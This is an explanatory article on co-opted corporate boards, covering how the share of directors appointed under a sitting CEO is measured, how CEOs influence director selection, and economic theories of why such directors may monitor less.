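# Directors Appointed Under a Sitting CEO: Co-opted Boards and the CEO as Chair

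## What is a co-opted board?

A co-opted board is a board of directors on which many members joined after the current chief executive took office. A board hires the chief executive, sets his or her pay and decides on dismissal. But as directors retire and new ones replace them, a chief executive who stays for some years is eventually judged mostly by directors who joined during his or her tenure, often with his or her help.

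The usual measure of board co-option comes from Coles, Daniel and Naveen's *Co-opted Boards* (2014). They counted the directors who had joined after the chief executive at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small listed American firms, and linked a high count to weaker monitoring.

### Boards and the people on them

Shareholders own a company but are too many and too scattered to run it, so they elect a board, typically of about ten people. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. Large companies rely on the words "under the direction of". Their directors meet several times a year and leave the daily work to executives, led by the chief executive officer (CEO), who usually also sits on the board.

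The chair leads the board and runs its meetings. Delaware law allows one person to hold any number of offices unless the company's charter or bylaws forbid it, so the CEO can also be the chair. Normally, each director has one vote and a decision needs a majority of the directors present. If all the directors on a board of ten attend, removing the CEO takes six votes.

An independent director is not an employee of the company and has no disqualifying business or family tie to it. The other directors are either insiders, who are executives of the company, or what researchers call "gray" directors, who are outsiders with some tie to it, such as a lawyer whose firm works for the company. In 2002 the two main American stock exchanges, the NYSE and Nasdaq, adopted rules that require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The exchanges also required the nominating committee,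 which proposes candidates for the board, to consist entirely of independent directors. Whether a director counts as independent does not depend on when they joined the board.

### How directors reach the board

Shareholders vote on directors at an annual meeting. The board proposes a list of candidates, called the slate, with one name for each open seat. Rival candidates appear only in a proxy fight, a rare event in which dissatisfied shareholders nominate their own. Otherwise, as Coles and colleagues note, the slate is almost always elected.

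Recent votes fit that description. Average support for director candidates was about 96% in the 2026 season up to mid-May, according to figures from the shareholder-vote consultancy Georgeson cited in Morrison's *Proxy Season Early Review* (2026). Median support is 98% across the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies, according to the ISS-Corporate analysis in Governance Intelligence's *Governance chairs remain under pressure* (2026).

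A candidate can even keep the seat without winning a majority of the votes. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 214*, part of a free legal casebook, explains that Delaware's default rule is plurality voting, under which the candidates with the most votes win. With one candidate per seat, a single vote is enough. Many companies add a policy that directors who fall short of a majority must offer to resign, but the board decides whether to accept. Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, a review by the voting adviser Glass Lewis, counted 63 American candidates who fell short of a majority in 2026, 28 of them at Russell 3000 companies. Only four of the 63 had left their boards, and boards had formally rejected the resignations of 11 others.

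Shareholders also have the stronger power to remove directors. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the shares can do so without giving a reason. But at companies with staggered boards, where directors are divided into two or three classes and only one class is up for election each year, shareholders can remove a director only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. When shareholders don't contest who sits on the board, its composition depends mainly on who chooses the nominees.

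### The measures

Coles and colleagues define a co-opted director as one who joined the board after the current CEO took office. They reason that CEOs generally have some influence over the slate, so directors who arrive during a CEO's term are more likely to owe that CEO something. The classification depends only on the date a director joined, and does not measure loyalty. A hostile director whom an activist investor forces onto the board in the CEO's third year counts as co-opted, while an old friend of the CEO who joined a year before the CEO's appointment does not.

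The main measure is a simple share:

*Co-option = number of co-opted directors ÷ total number of directors*

It runs from 0, when every director was there before the CEO, to 1, when every director came later.

A director who joined last month and one who has worked beside the CEO for nine years weigh the same in that fraction. Coles and colleagues therefore also built a tenure-weighted version, on the assumption that co-opted directors gain influence the longer they serve:

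*Tenure-weighted co-option = years of board service of the co-opted directors, added up ÷ years of board service of all directors, added up*

On any board with both co-opted and other directors, this second figure is lower than the first, because co-opted directors by definition joined after the CEO took office and so have served for less time than the others.

Co-option rises with a CEO's years in office, and long-serving CEOs may be powerful for other reasons. For statistical work, Coles and colleagues therefore estimated the level of co-option expected for a given CEO tenure and subtracted it from the actual level. They call the difference residual co-option. A positive value means the board has more co-opted directors than the CEO's tenure would predict.

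A director can be co-opted or not, and independent or not, so each director falls into one of four groups. The most important group in this research is the independent directors who were already on the board when the CEO took office. They are, broadly, the outsiders who hired the CEO, and their share of the whole board is called *non-co-opted independence*.

### A worked example

For example, a board of ten might have seven independent directors, four of whom joined after the CEO took office. The other three are the CEO, a relative of the founder, and the finance chief. The CEO already had a board seat before being promoted, and of these three only the finance chief joined after the CEO took office.

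| | Joined after the CEO took office | On the board before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 4 (co-opted independence) | 3 (non-co-opted independence) | 7 (independence) |
| **Not independent** | 1 (co-opted non-independence) | 2 (non-co-opted non-independence) | 3 |
| **Total** | 5 (co-option) | 5 | 10 |

Co-option is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. Independence is 0.7, which comfortably meets the exchanges' majority rule. Non-co-opted independence is 0.3.

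Suppose the five co-opted directors have served 3 years on average and the other five 9 years. The co-opted directors account for 15 of the board's 60 total years of service, so tenure-weighted co-option is 15 ÷ 60, or 0.25. If nobody joins or leaves for another five years, the averages rise to 8 and 14 years. Simple co-option is still 0.5, but tenure-weighted co-option rises to 40 ÷ 110, or about 0.36.

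A change of CEO has a much more abrupt effect. Suppose the CEO steps down as chief executive but stays on the board, and the finance chief takes over. Co-option drops to 0 that day because all ten directors joined before the new CEO took office. Non-co-opted independence rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The board has the same seven independent directors, but the four who joined under the old CEO no longer count as co-opted.

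### Typical values, and why they drift

Coles and colleagues calculated these figures for about 18,200 company-years (one company in one year) between 1996 and 2010. Co-option averaged 0.47, so on average nearly half of a board's directors had arrived after the CEO, but it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Tenure-weighted co-option averaged 0.31. Its median was 0.17, so on half of the boards the co-opted directors held about a sixth or less of the total years of service.

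Independent directors made up 69% of the average board over the same period, but only about half of them had joined before the CEO. Co-opted independent directors were 35% of the board and non-co-opted ones 34%. The non-co-opted group was too small to carry a vote on its own, and Coles and colleagues concede that such a minority might have little influence. They also found almost no correlation between co-option and independence (−0.07), so knowing the proportion of independent directors on a board barely helps to predict how many of its members joined before the CEO.

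Coles and colleagues sorted CEOs into eleven groups by time in office, from a year or less to more than ten years. The share of independent directors stayed close to 69% across the groups, while the share of co-opted directors rose with the CEO's time in office.

Suppose the ten-member board has seven independent directors on the CEO's first day, all appointed before the CEO. Over the next few years, four of them retire and the board replaces each with another independent director. Independence stays at 0.7, but non-co-opted independence falls from 0.7 to 0.3 because the four replacements joined after the CEO.

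While the same CEO remains, replacing a director can raise co-option or leave it unchanged but cannot lower it, because the successor is always co-opted. Co-option falls only if a co-opted director leaves and the seat stays empty, or if the company changes its CEO.

Boards have become more independent since those years. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* (Hasan and Miah, 2025) cites figures showing that independent directors made up 84% of American boards in 2011 and 86% in 2021. *Proxy Season 2026* (Kim and Huang, 2026) also reports a rise over time in both the S&P 500 and the Russell 3000. Those percentages cover different companies from the 1996–2010 sample, so the difference from 69% doesn't measure the change precisely. But insiders and gray directors now hold so few seats that most directors who join under a sitting CEO probably count as independent.

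### How fast boards turn over now

The published averages end in 2010. Naveen (2014), in *Data*, has since extended the underlying company-level figures to 2022 for other researchers to use. The number of new appointments gives a rough idea of the current pace.

The *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot*, by the director and executive recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, covers 488 S&P 500 companies. Their boards appointed 364 new independent directors, about 7% of all 5,204 directors. That was the fewest since 2016, down from 456 in 2021.

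If 7% of board seats get a new director each year, 56% (0.93⁸) would still have the same director after eight years, which is about the average tenure of the CEOs whom Coles and colleagues studied. Directors who joined after the CEO would hold the other 44%.

This is an extrapolation from one year, and it depends on several assumptions:

- **The rate stays at 7%.** At the 9% that Spencer Stuart gives for 2021, the eight-year figure would be about 53%.
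- **New directors leave as often as old ones.** They probably don't. The independent directors who left in 2026 had served 11.3 years on average. If no newcomer left within the eight years, the share would be eight times 7%, or 56%.
- **Only independent directors join.** The 364 leaves out new executives on the board, while the 5,204 appears to include directors of every kind. It works out at 10.7 per company, against an average board size of 10.6, and the *2024 U.S. Board Index* (2024) likewise sets 406 new directors against a total of 5,289 directors on S&P 500 boards. Counting new insiders would push the estimate up.
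- **Boards stay the same size.** This one looks safe over a single year, since 377 independent directors left and 364 arrived.

The middle two assumptions both lower the estimate, so 44% is more likely too low than too high if the pace holds. The figure also describes an average company, and companies vary. Half of the boards appointed no new independent director in 2026, while 18% appointed more than one.

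*S&P 500 Board Practices Benchmarking* (Morrison, 2025) reports that independent directors at S&P 500 companies have an average tenure of 7.8 years. A CEO with eight years in the job has therefore served slightly longer than the average independent director.

### The older meaning of "co-opt"

Long before anyone measured co-option, company directors said that a board co-opted a member when it filled an empty seat itself, without waiting for a shareholder vote. Directors sometimes resign or die between shareholder meetings, and H2O's *DGCL Sec. 223* explains that a Delaware board can then appoint a replacement unless the company's charter or bylaws provide otherwise. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 223. Vacancies and newly created directorships* (2012), a majority of the directors still in office, or a sole remaining director, can make the appointment. The board can fill new seats it creates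 by enlarging itself in the same way.

The older sense of "co-opted" depends on how a director was appointed, while the measure used by Coles and colleagues depends on whether the director joined after the CEO took office. A director whom the board appoints to fill a vacancy in the CEO's fourth year is co-opted in both senses. One who first joins through an ordinary shareholder vote that year is co-opted only in the newer sense. One who filled a vacancy two years before the CEO took office is co-opted only in the older sense.

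Hasan and Miah combine two meanings of co-option. They describe it as adding directors between annual meetings, but then adopt the definition of Coles and colleagues, which counts directors appointed after the CEO took office. They also contrast a co-opted board with a "regular" one, which shareholders appoint and over which the CEO has no apparent influence. This contrast is weak because the board normally nominates the candidates for election at an annual meeting, and a director elected there after the CEO took office is still co-opted under the second definition. Their sample of 30 articles also includes a 2012 British study by Williams and colleagues that uses the term in another sense, to describe co-option by neoliberal politics.

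## How does a CEO influence who joins the board?

A director's joining date shows which CEO was in office, but not whether that CEO influenced the appointment. CEOs can take part by sitting on the nominating committee, suggesting names to it, or objecting to other people's suggestions. Their former colleagues may also reach boards more easily than strangers do, even without the CEO's help. In the 2000s, new stock exchange rules largely stopped CEOs from sitting on nominating committees. Informal influence is harder to regulate, and the evidence suggests that much of it survived.

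### Sitting on the nominating committee

In the 1990s a CEO could openly help choose the directors who would judge his or her work. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) studied the effects of this in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*. They counted a CEO as involved if he or she sat on the nominating committee, or if the company had no such committee, because they presumed that the CEO then played a central part in the choice.

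*Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors* (Yermack 2002) follows up a study of 766 appointments of outside directors at Fortune 500 companies, excluding financial firms and electric utilities. The companies announced the appointments between 1994 and 1996 in their proxy statements, the documents that shareholders receive before an annual meeting. According to Yermack, the original study classified directors as gray rather than independent if they had a consulting contract with the company, worked for a firm that did significant business with it, were related to one of its top managers, or had interlocking board seats with the CEO. After some corrections to the sample, the follow-up study had 607 independent directors and 127 gray ones, so about one new outside director in six had a disclosed conflict of interest.

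Companies whose CEO was involved in selecting directors appointed fewer independent directors and more gray ones. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share prices reacted significantly less favorably than those of companies whose CEO was not involved. All the directors in that comparison were formally independent, so the label can't explain the difference, but other features of the companies might. A company that lets its CEO help pick the board may have weak governance in other respects, and good candidates may avoid it.

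In an earlier draft, Shivdasani and Yermack (1998) also reported that independent directors who joined when the CEO was involved in choosing them were more likely to sit on many other boards. Activist investors dislike this practice, and such directors presumably have less time for each board.

French evidence suggests that whether the CEO sits on the nominating committee also affects the chances of candidates with a reputation for toughness. *Shaping the Labor Market for Directors*, a study of directors at 200 listed French companies, found that those with a stronger reputation for increasing boards' control over management later won more seats on boards whose nominating committee excluded the CEO.

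### The rules of 2002

Shivdasani and Yermack counted a CEO as involved in choosing directors if the CEO sat on the nominating committee or the company had no such committee. The rules that the NYSE and Nasdaq proposed in 2002, after a series of corporate scandals, ruled out both situations. They required companies to have a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors, which excluded the CEO as an employee.

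Companies largely complied. Coles and colleagues applied the same definition to their S&P 1500 sample and found that the CEO was involved in selecting directors at about 54% of companies in 1998, the first year with committee data, and at 1.9% by 2010. Some of the decline might have happened without the rules, since Shivdasani and Yermack had already noticed companies removing their CEOs from director selection in the 1990s.

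Co-option was only weakly related to CEO involvement, with a correlation of 0.11 across the whole period. It builds up as directors retire, whether or not the CEO sits on the committee. The requirement for an independent majority increased co-option at some companies, because those that fell short appointed new independent directors, who joined under the sitting CEO and therefore counted as co-opted. Researchers later used this side effect as a natural experiment.

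A company could also keep to the rules and still give its CEO a formal role in the search. In 2011 Hewlett-Packard's nominating committee let the new CEO, Léo Apotheker, join a separate ad hoc committee that looked for possible directors. That group selected four people with professional ties to Apotheker, and investors and proxy advisers heavily criticized the board. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) describes the case and provides the best figures on how often CEOs suggest candidates.

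### Suggesting names

The exchange rules described here do not stop a CEO from suggesting candidates to an independent committee. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring companies to disclose in the proxy statement what type of source recommended each new independent nominee: a shareholder, a non-executive director, the CEO, another executive, a search firm, or some other specified source. If the CEO asks an outside party to evaluate someone and that party then recommends the person, the company must list both. The SEC had proposed that companies identify the individual recommender, but commenters objected that this could have a "chilling effect on the search process."

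Ferri and colleagues searched the proxy statements for 20,746 independent directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2019 and found a recommender for 5,590 of them. Search firms had recommended 42.0% of this smaller group, sitting independent directors 28.9%, the CEO 14.7% and other executives 5.2%. Shareholders accounted for 9.8% and other sources for 7.8%, mostly through agreements with investors or through mergers and spin-offs. The percentages total more than 100% because some directors had several recommenders.

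Years after CEOs had left the nominating committees, the CEO or another executive had still put forward about 20% of the new independent directors with a known source. That is a substantial share, but most directors who count as co-opted probably did not get their seats through an acknowledged recommendation from the CEO. If co-option weakens monitoring because directors feel they owe the CEO their seats, the CEO must often influence appointments in less visible ways.

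#### The missing disclosures

These percentages exclude the 73.1% of new directors for whom companies gave no source. During the period, 59.1% of companies never disclosed a source. Of the companies that disclosed one at least once, only 24% did so for every new director.

Companies face almost no penalty for breaking the rule. Ferri and colleagues found only about a dozen letters in which the SEC asked a company for the missing information, and a company that receives one just has to correct its disclosure. Compliance seems to have fallen since 2004, the rule's first year, when it was 40% in a random sample of 500 new directors.

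In one of the letters, sent in May 2018, the SEC asked Natus Medical, a medical device company, who had recommended a nominee named Weiss, which the company had not disclosed. Two days later the company disclosed that its chief executive had brought Weiss to the committee's attention.

Because companies did not disclose who recommended so many of their new directors, the true share recommended by the CEO or other executives could be anywhere from about 5%, if they recommended none of those directors, to about 78%, if they recommended all of them. Neither extreme is plausible. Companies that never disclosed were mostly small, and Ferri and colleagues think many overlooked the rule. Among small companies that did disclose, the CEO and other executives recommended about 22% of new directors, close to the overall figure.

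Some companies disclosed the source for certain directors but not for others, and the omissions appear to be selective. Within the same company, the source was 5.7 percentage points more likely to be missing if the new director had previously worked with the CEO or another executive, and 9.5 points more likely if the director was over 70. Directors over 70 are more common among CEOs' candidates than among search firms' candidates. The 20% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

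#### How the CEO's candidates differ

Ferri and colleagues compared directors according to who had recommended them, excluding those recommended by more than one type of source. They grouped CEOs with other executives, who have similar interests in the choice of directors.

| | Search firm | Independent directors | CEO or other executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directors | 2,226 | 1,291 | 789 |
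| Had worked with the CEO or another executive before | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| Joined a company whose CEO was also chair | 42% | 40% | 53% |
| Had never sat on a listed company's board | 31% | 45% | 49% |
| Had been CEO of a listed company | 33% | 21% | 22% |
| Women | 38% | 30% | 24% |
| Faced dissent above 20% at least once on the new board | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| Faced dissent above 20% at least once on earlier boards | 16% | 15% | 17% |

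The table gives little support for the benign explanation that boards ask CEOs for names because CEOs know impressive people whom the other directors don't. The CEO's candidates were hardly more likely than those of independent directors to have run a listed company, and less likely to have led a board as independent chair or lead director. The CEO's candidates were more common where the CEO was also the chair and had been in office longer, which fits the view that powerful CEOs get their own candidates accepted.

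The voting figures are more direct evidence of how the directors behaved. Dissent here means the share of votes against a director's re-election, including abstentions. Dissent above 20% is unusual, and investors often use such votes to object to decisions that favor management. One in five of the CEO's candidates received that much dissent at least once, compared with 14% of those recommended by independent directors and 8% of those from search firms.

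Ferri and colleagues tested whether CEOs simply recommend people who have always sided with management. They compared the votes that directors recommended by the CEO and directors recommended by others had received on other boards before the appointment, and found almost no difference. They infer that the source of the recommendation affects how a director behaves afterward, consciously or not.

That inference is weaker than it looks. Nearly half of the CEO's candidates had held no earlier board seat, so they had no earlier record. Among the CEO's candidates the rate of dissent rose only from 17% to 20%, while among the search firms' candidates it fell from 16% to 8%, so most of the gap between the two groups comes from that fall. Shareholders may also have been voting against the board as a whole. Ferri and colleagues adjusted for company size, valuation, profitability, recent share returns,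 industry and year, and the CEO's candidates were still 4.4 percentage points more likely to face high dissent than candidates recommended by independent directors. But they did not adjust for whether the CEO was also the chair, or for other features of governance that might annoy shareholders and also make a CEO's recommendation more likely to succeed.

Older evidence also suggests that selection matters. According to the summary in Fracassi and Tate's *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), Zajac and Westphal (1996) found that companies where the CEO had more control over choosing directors were more likely to add ones with a history of CEO-friendly policies at other companies. That study looked at policies directors had helped introduce, which may capture sympathy for management better than occasional protest votes do. CEOs may well choose sympathetic directors and also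 win more sympathy from them.

### Vetting and vetoing

CEOs can shape a board without proposing anyone. Coles and colleagues assume that CEOs at least approve the slate before it goes to shareholders. A nominating committee that expects a new director to work with the CEO for years has reason to find out whether the two get along. It may also drop a candidate the CEO objects to, or never suggest one it expects the CEO to dislike.

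Nobody has good figures on how often CEOs screen board candidates. Proxy statements do not list rejected candidates, and the SEC's rule covers only nominees. Ferri and colleagues acknowledge that they see only the candidates who were chosen and cannot tell why a board preferred them to others. A search-firm candidate whom the CEO interviewed and approved would therefore look the same in their data as one the CEO had never met.

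Search firms seem to widen the pool of candidates. About 26% of their candidates had worked with someone already on the board, against 42% of the candidates whom independent directors recommended. But when a search firm's candidate had such a tie, it was to the CEO or another executive 70% of the time. A search firm wants to be known for independent judgment, but it also wants repeat business from the company, including contracts to recruit executives. Ferri and colleagues raise the possibility that some firms guess or are told whom the board or CEO prefers, then propose that person. They have no direct evidence of this, and they found that even search-firm candidates with ties to the board had stronger executive experience than other groups, which suggests that the firms usually do more than approve a preferred candidate.

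The CEO can also influence the recommendations of independent directors. Some of those directors got their own seats on the CEO's recommendation, and they may look for the same qualities in a colleague. This is one reason Ferri and colleagues treat their count of the CEO's candidates as a lower bound on the CEO's influence.

### Shared networks

Boards mostly recruit people their members already know, either directly or through someone else. Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, in *Director Appointments*, studied 9,923 appointments between 2003 and 2014 using BoardEx, a database of directors' and executives' careers. They counted a direct tie if the new director and a board member had worked at the same company as executives or directors, and an indirect tie if the two had a former colleague in common.

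The average board had a direct tie to just over 0.4% of the people in the database, yet 29% of new directors had a direct tie to the board they joined. When indirect ties are included, 69% of new directors came from the 13% of people connected to the board. At S&P 500 companies, 90% did. School and social ties mattered far less. Fewer than 2% of new directors had only those ties.

Taken at face value, the 69% and 13% imply that a connected person was about 15 times as likely to get a seat as an unconnected one. Much of that gap exists because the database includes many people who were never serious candidates. Cai and colleagues therefore compared each new director with people who joined the boards of similar companies in the same metropolitan area at around the same time, and who were evidently qualified and willing to serve. In a working version of the paper, a connection raised the odds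 of appointment by 64% compared with this group. In the published version, a connected candidate was twice as likely to be appointed, according to *Director Appointments* (2022), a summary by Drexel University's LeBow College of Business. The effect was larger for ties to the CEO than for ties to the board in general, which is some of the clearest evidence that CEOs influence the choice even without a seat on the committee.

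#### Ties to the board and ties to the CEO

Recruiting through acquaintances has advantages. Directors who have worked together may trust each other sooner, and someone on the board can vouch for a candidate's ability. Cai and colleagues expected these advantages to matter most at complex companies and at those in fast-growing or highly competitive industries, where boards must decide quickly. Those companies did appoint more connected directors. Drexel University's LeBow College of Business reports that share prices rose when companies announced a connected director, and that the gain was 1.5% higher at more complex companies. Connections also made boards more willing to appoint people unlike themselves, such as a first woman on an all-male board or someone from a different industry.

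Share prices fell when companies announced the appointment of a director with ties to the CEO, and these directors later received fewer votes from shareholders. Companies with weak internal controls were more likely to make these appointments.

A company's hidden problems might cause both the choice of a connected director and the market's reaction. Cai and colleagues tried to address this by using two kinds of events outside the company's control: deaths of executives or directors elsewhere in the board's network, which leave the board fewer acquaintances to draw on, and mergers between companies in the network, which give it more. The method assumes that these events affect how investors react to a particular new director only by changing how likely the board is to appoint someone it knows. It helps support the findings on board ties in general, though no test can fully confirm that assumption.

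Ferri and colleagues found no similar fall when the CEO or another executive had recommended the director. Over the three days around the announcement, the average share price moved by 0.06% relative to the market, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two results are compatible because companies do not usually reveal who recommended a director when they announce the appointment. Investors can look up whether a director has worked with an executive before, but only a quarter of the recommended directors had.

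#### Directors who resemble the CEO

A CEO may also favor people of a similar background without having met them. Westphal and Zajac (1995) found that new directors tended to resemble the CEO when the CEO had more power than the board, and the existing directors when the board had more power. Fracassi and Tate explain that the similarity measure covered age, professional background, level of education, and whether a person was an insider or an outsider. Boards more similar to their CEO also paid the CEO more.

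Resemblance is an indirect sign of influence, since two people of the same age with careers in finance may have nothing else in common. Fracassi and Tate looked for experiences that directors and CEOs had shared. Their data covered 20,189 directors at 2,083 S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2007. They recorded whether a director and the CEO currently served together at another organization, had worked at the same company in the past, had attended the same school at the same time, or were active in the same club or charity. They did not count earlier work together at the company itself. About one in six of the directors they classified in a given year had at least one tie to the CEO.

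Fracassi and Tate found that companies with powerful CEOs were more likely to add outside directors who already had ties to the CEO. They measured power mainly by legal provisions that protect managers from shareholders, and got similar results using the CEO's time in office and number of top posts held.

#### What the ties do to a company's value

Fracassi and Tate found that a company's value rose when a director with ties to the CEO died or retired, and rose significantly more than when the departing director had no such ties. They studied deaths and retirements because these usually have little to do with how the company is performing. The result suggests that companies don't benefit overall when powerful CEOs bring in acquaintances, even if those CEOs know who is good or share information more freely with people they trust. Retirements are weaker evidence than deaths because directors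 can choose when to retire, but that would explain the result only if the timing differed between directors with ties and those without.

Ties between directors and the CEO reduced company value most where shareholders had weak rights, so other checks on management may partly make up for a friendly board. Some of the value may be lost through major takeovers, which CEOs often initiate but the board has to approve. Companies with more of these ties bid more often, and their bids cost their shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than the bids of other companies.

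Many of these directors qualified as independent, because the stock exchanges' rules allow a director to have once worked at the same company as the CEO or to belong to the same club. In the raw data, Fracassi and Tate found no significant relation between a board's share of independent directors and the company's value, but they found a positive one when they reclassified directors with ties to the CEO as insiders. Boards became more independent after the reforms of 2002, even at companies that had already met the new standards. But the share of directors with ties to the CEO did not change significantly, and neither did how likely companies were to appoint them.

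## Why would a director appointed under a CEO monitor less?

Most directors who join under a sitting CEO have no known tie to that CEO. If they too monitor less, such ties cannot be the whole reason. The CEO may favor candidates who already agree with management (selection). The new director may feel indebted for the seat (reciprocity) or want to keep it (self-interest). Or the CEO may have done so well that the board sees little point in monitoring closely (earned trust). Earned trust is the least worrying explanation for shareholders, because they lose little when a board stops monitoring a CEO who is very probably good.

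### Four explanations and their predictions

A CEO may select directors who have always sided with management. If so, these directors should have been lenient on earlier boards and should stay lenient under the next CEO. Earlier shareholder votes against CEO-recommended directors showed little sign of past leniency, though protest votes are a rough measure of it.

A director motivated by reciprocity should go easy on the CEO who helped them, even in a final year on the board with nothing left to gain, but not on that CEO's successor. Bebchuk and Fried (2005) argue in *Pay without Performance* that psychological and social forces such as reciprocity affect directors alongside financial incentives. They expect most people to go along with a colleague's interests as long as the decision follows common practice and is easy to justify.

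Self-interest gives directors a reason not to oppose the CEO, because they could lose future pay and favors. Weisbach (2006) describes these benefits in *Optimal Executive Compensation vs. Managerial Power*, a review of Bebchuk and Fried's 2004 book. Directors of the 200 largest American companies received about $152,000 a year in 2002, and some had perks such as free flights on the airline they oversaw. A CEO can also send business to a director's firm, direct company donations to a director's favorite causes, or help a director win seats on other boards. Directors usually own some shares and care about their reputations, but Weisbach agrees with Bebchuk and Fried that these incentives probably matter less than the benefits of supporting the CEO.

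If the CEO influences who is nominated to the board, directors who arrived before the CEO have the same reason to avoid a quarrel, since they also want to keep their seats. Self-interest can therefore explain a timid board more easily than it can explain why co-opted directors would be more timid than their colleagues. Explaining that difference requires a further assumption, for example that newer directors expect to serve longer and so have more to lose.

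A whole board can also monitor less because the CEO has earned its trust. CEOs who do badly often leave before many new directors have joined, so those with highly co-opted boards probably have better records than most. A good record could therefore lead to both co-option and light monitoring, without either causing the other.

| If this were the only cause | Would the director be lenient toward other CEOs? | Would directors who joined before the CEO monitor more? | When would monitoring become stricter? |
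|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Yes | Yes | When someone else chooses the directors |
| **Reciprocity** | No | Yes | When the CEO who helped them leaves |
| **Self-interest** | Yes, if those CEOs influence renomination | Not necessarily | When the CEO loses influence over seats, or the director plans to leave anyway |
| **Earned trust** | Only toward those with good records | No | When results worsen |

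### The bargaining model

The standard formal account of earned trust comes from Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*. They wanted to explain how a CEO can help choose the board and often still face effective monitoring from it. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe the model in words. It runs as follows:

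1. The company earns a profit under the current CEO. Nobody knows exactly how able the CEO is, so the board uses the profit to revise its estimate.
2. The board can dismiss the CEO and hire a replacement from a pool of candidates. If it keeps the CEO, the two sides bargain over future pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board.
3. The board decides whether to collect a further signal about the ability of whoever is now CEO. Collecting it is costly, and directors who are close to the CEO dislike doing it more.
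4. If the board has collected the signal, it revises its estimate again and decides whether to keep or replace the CEO.
5. The company earns its final profit, which is higher on average if the CEO in charge is abler.

Independence in this model means willingness to monitor. An outsider who meets every stock exchange rule but dislikes confronting the CEO counts as less independent than one who doesn't mind. That makes the model relevant to co-option, where most new directors are formally independent.

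The CEO values the job for more than its pay, and the signal in step 3 can only raise the risk of losing it, so the CEO wants directors who are less likely to monitor. A CEO with an above-average record has the leverage to get such directors because the board would struggle to find an equally good replacement. Untested candidates lack this leverage because they compete with one another.

A board rewards a successful CEO partly by giving up some independence, rather than with money alone, because it loses less that way. Each board regards its current level of independence as about right, so a small change does it little harm, while every extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar. Suppose the board loses *d*² when its independence changes by *d*, and loses *d* when it gives a raise of *d*. If *d* is 0.1, it loses 0.01 from the change in independence and 0.1 from the raise. If the new board then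 regards its own lower level of independence as right, another small concession will also do it little harm.

A CEO who performs well thus ends up with a less independent board, and one who performs badly risks dismissal.

### A worked example

Information about a CEO is useful to a board only if it might change the decision to keep the CEO. The better the CEO already looks, the less likely new information is to change that decision. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly the value of information falls.

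Suppose a replacement would be worth 0, and the board currently gives its CEO a rating of *m* on the same scale. New information would move that rating up or down by a normally distributed amount, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the new rating is below 0, the board replaces the CEO and gets 0 instead of something negative. For a CEO with a rating of 0 or more, the average gain from being able to do this is:

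*Value of checking = φ(m) − m × [1 − Φ(m)]*

Here φ(*m*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *m*, and Φ(*m*) is the probability that a random draw from that curve falls below *m*.

| CEO's current rating | Chance that checking leads to replacement | Average gain if it does | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.37 | under 0.01 |

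Suppose that checking costs a detached board 0.05 and a friendly board 0.20. Both boards would check a CEO with a rating of 0, and neither would check one with a rating of 2. Only the detached board would check a CEO with a rating of 1. That CEO would avoid a 16% chance of dismissal by getting friendly directors instead of detached ones.

Checking a CEO can also be less worthwhile after a long time in office. Adams and colleagues explain, drawing on later work by Hermalin, that new information is worth more when the CEO is relatively unknown than when the CEO is an established veteran. If the board already knows its CEO well, the change in the rating from new information might have a standard deviation of only 0.5. Checking a CEO with a rating of 1 would then be worth about 0.004 instead of 0.08.

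The example leaves out much of Hermalin and Weisbach's model. In the model, the board works out its rating from past profit, whereas in the example the rating is given. The model also includes a negotiation over pay and new directors, and the costs of checking depend on who sits on the board afterwards. The example has no negotiation, and its costs are fixed. A replacement's ability is also uncertain in the model, and the board can investigate it, while in the example the replacement's value is known.

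### The managerial power view

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a CEO earns a weaker board by being hard to replace, but Bebchuk and Fried think CEOs often get one without earning it. Economists studying pay have usually assumed that boards bargain at arm's length to get the best deal for shareholders. Bebchuk and Fried argue that executives have too much influence over directors for them to do this properly, and that shareholders therefore pay executives more for weaker incentives.

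If companies replaced all their directors and executives but kept the same system, Bebchuk and Fried would expect the newcomers to behave in much the same way. This points mainly to self-interest and reciprocity, because if selection alone explained weak monitoring, different people would behave differently.

Bebchuk and Fried say that, besides market pressure, CEO pay is limited by "outrage", the damage to executives and directors when the public considers pay excessive. In their account, a company pays its CEO as much as public opinion will tolerate, rather than just enough to keep the CEO from leaving, as in the arm's-length account. This is the vaguest part of their theory. Weisbach asks why large sums for athletes and entertainers do not cause similar anger, and cites the economist Kevin Murphy's complaint that the constraint is "sufficiently vague as to be irrefutable."

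Bebchuk and Fried cite an estimate that listed American companies paid their top five executives a total of $351 billion between 1993 and 2003, or 6.6% of the companies' earnings. They do not claim that all of this pay was excessive, and they suspect that distorted incentives cost shareholders more than the excess pay did.

Shareholders might sometimes choose a weak board themselves. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a strong board can use the threat of firing to cut a CEO's pay after he or she has already worked hard. A CEO who foresees this has less reason to make the effort. A weak board cannot make the threat, so its CEO works harder. A weak board is therefore not enough to show that a CEO has taken something from shareholders.

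### Which evidence separates the two views?

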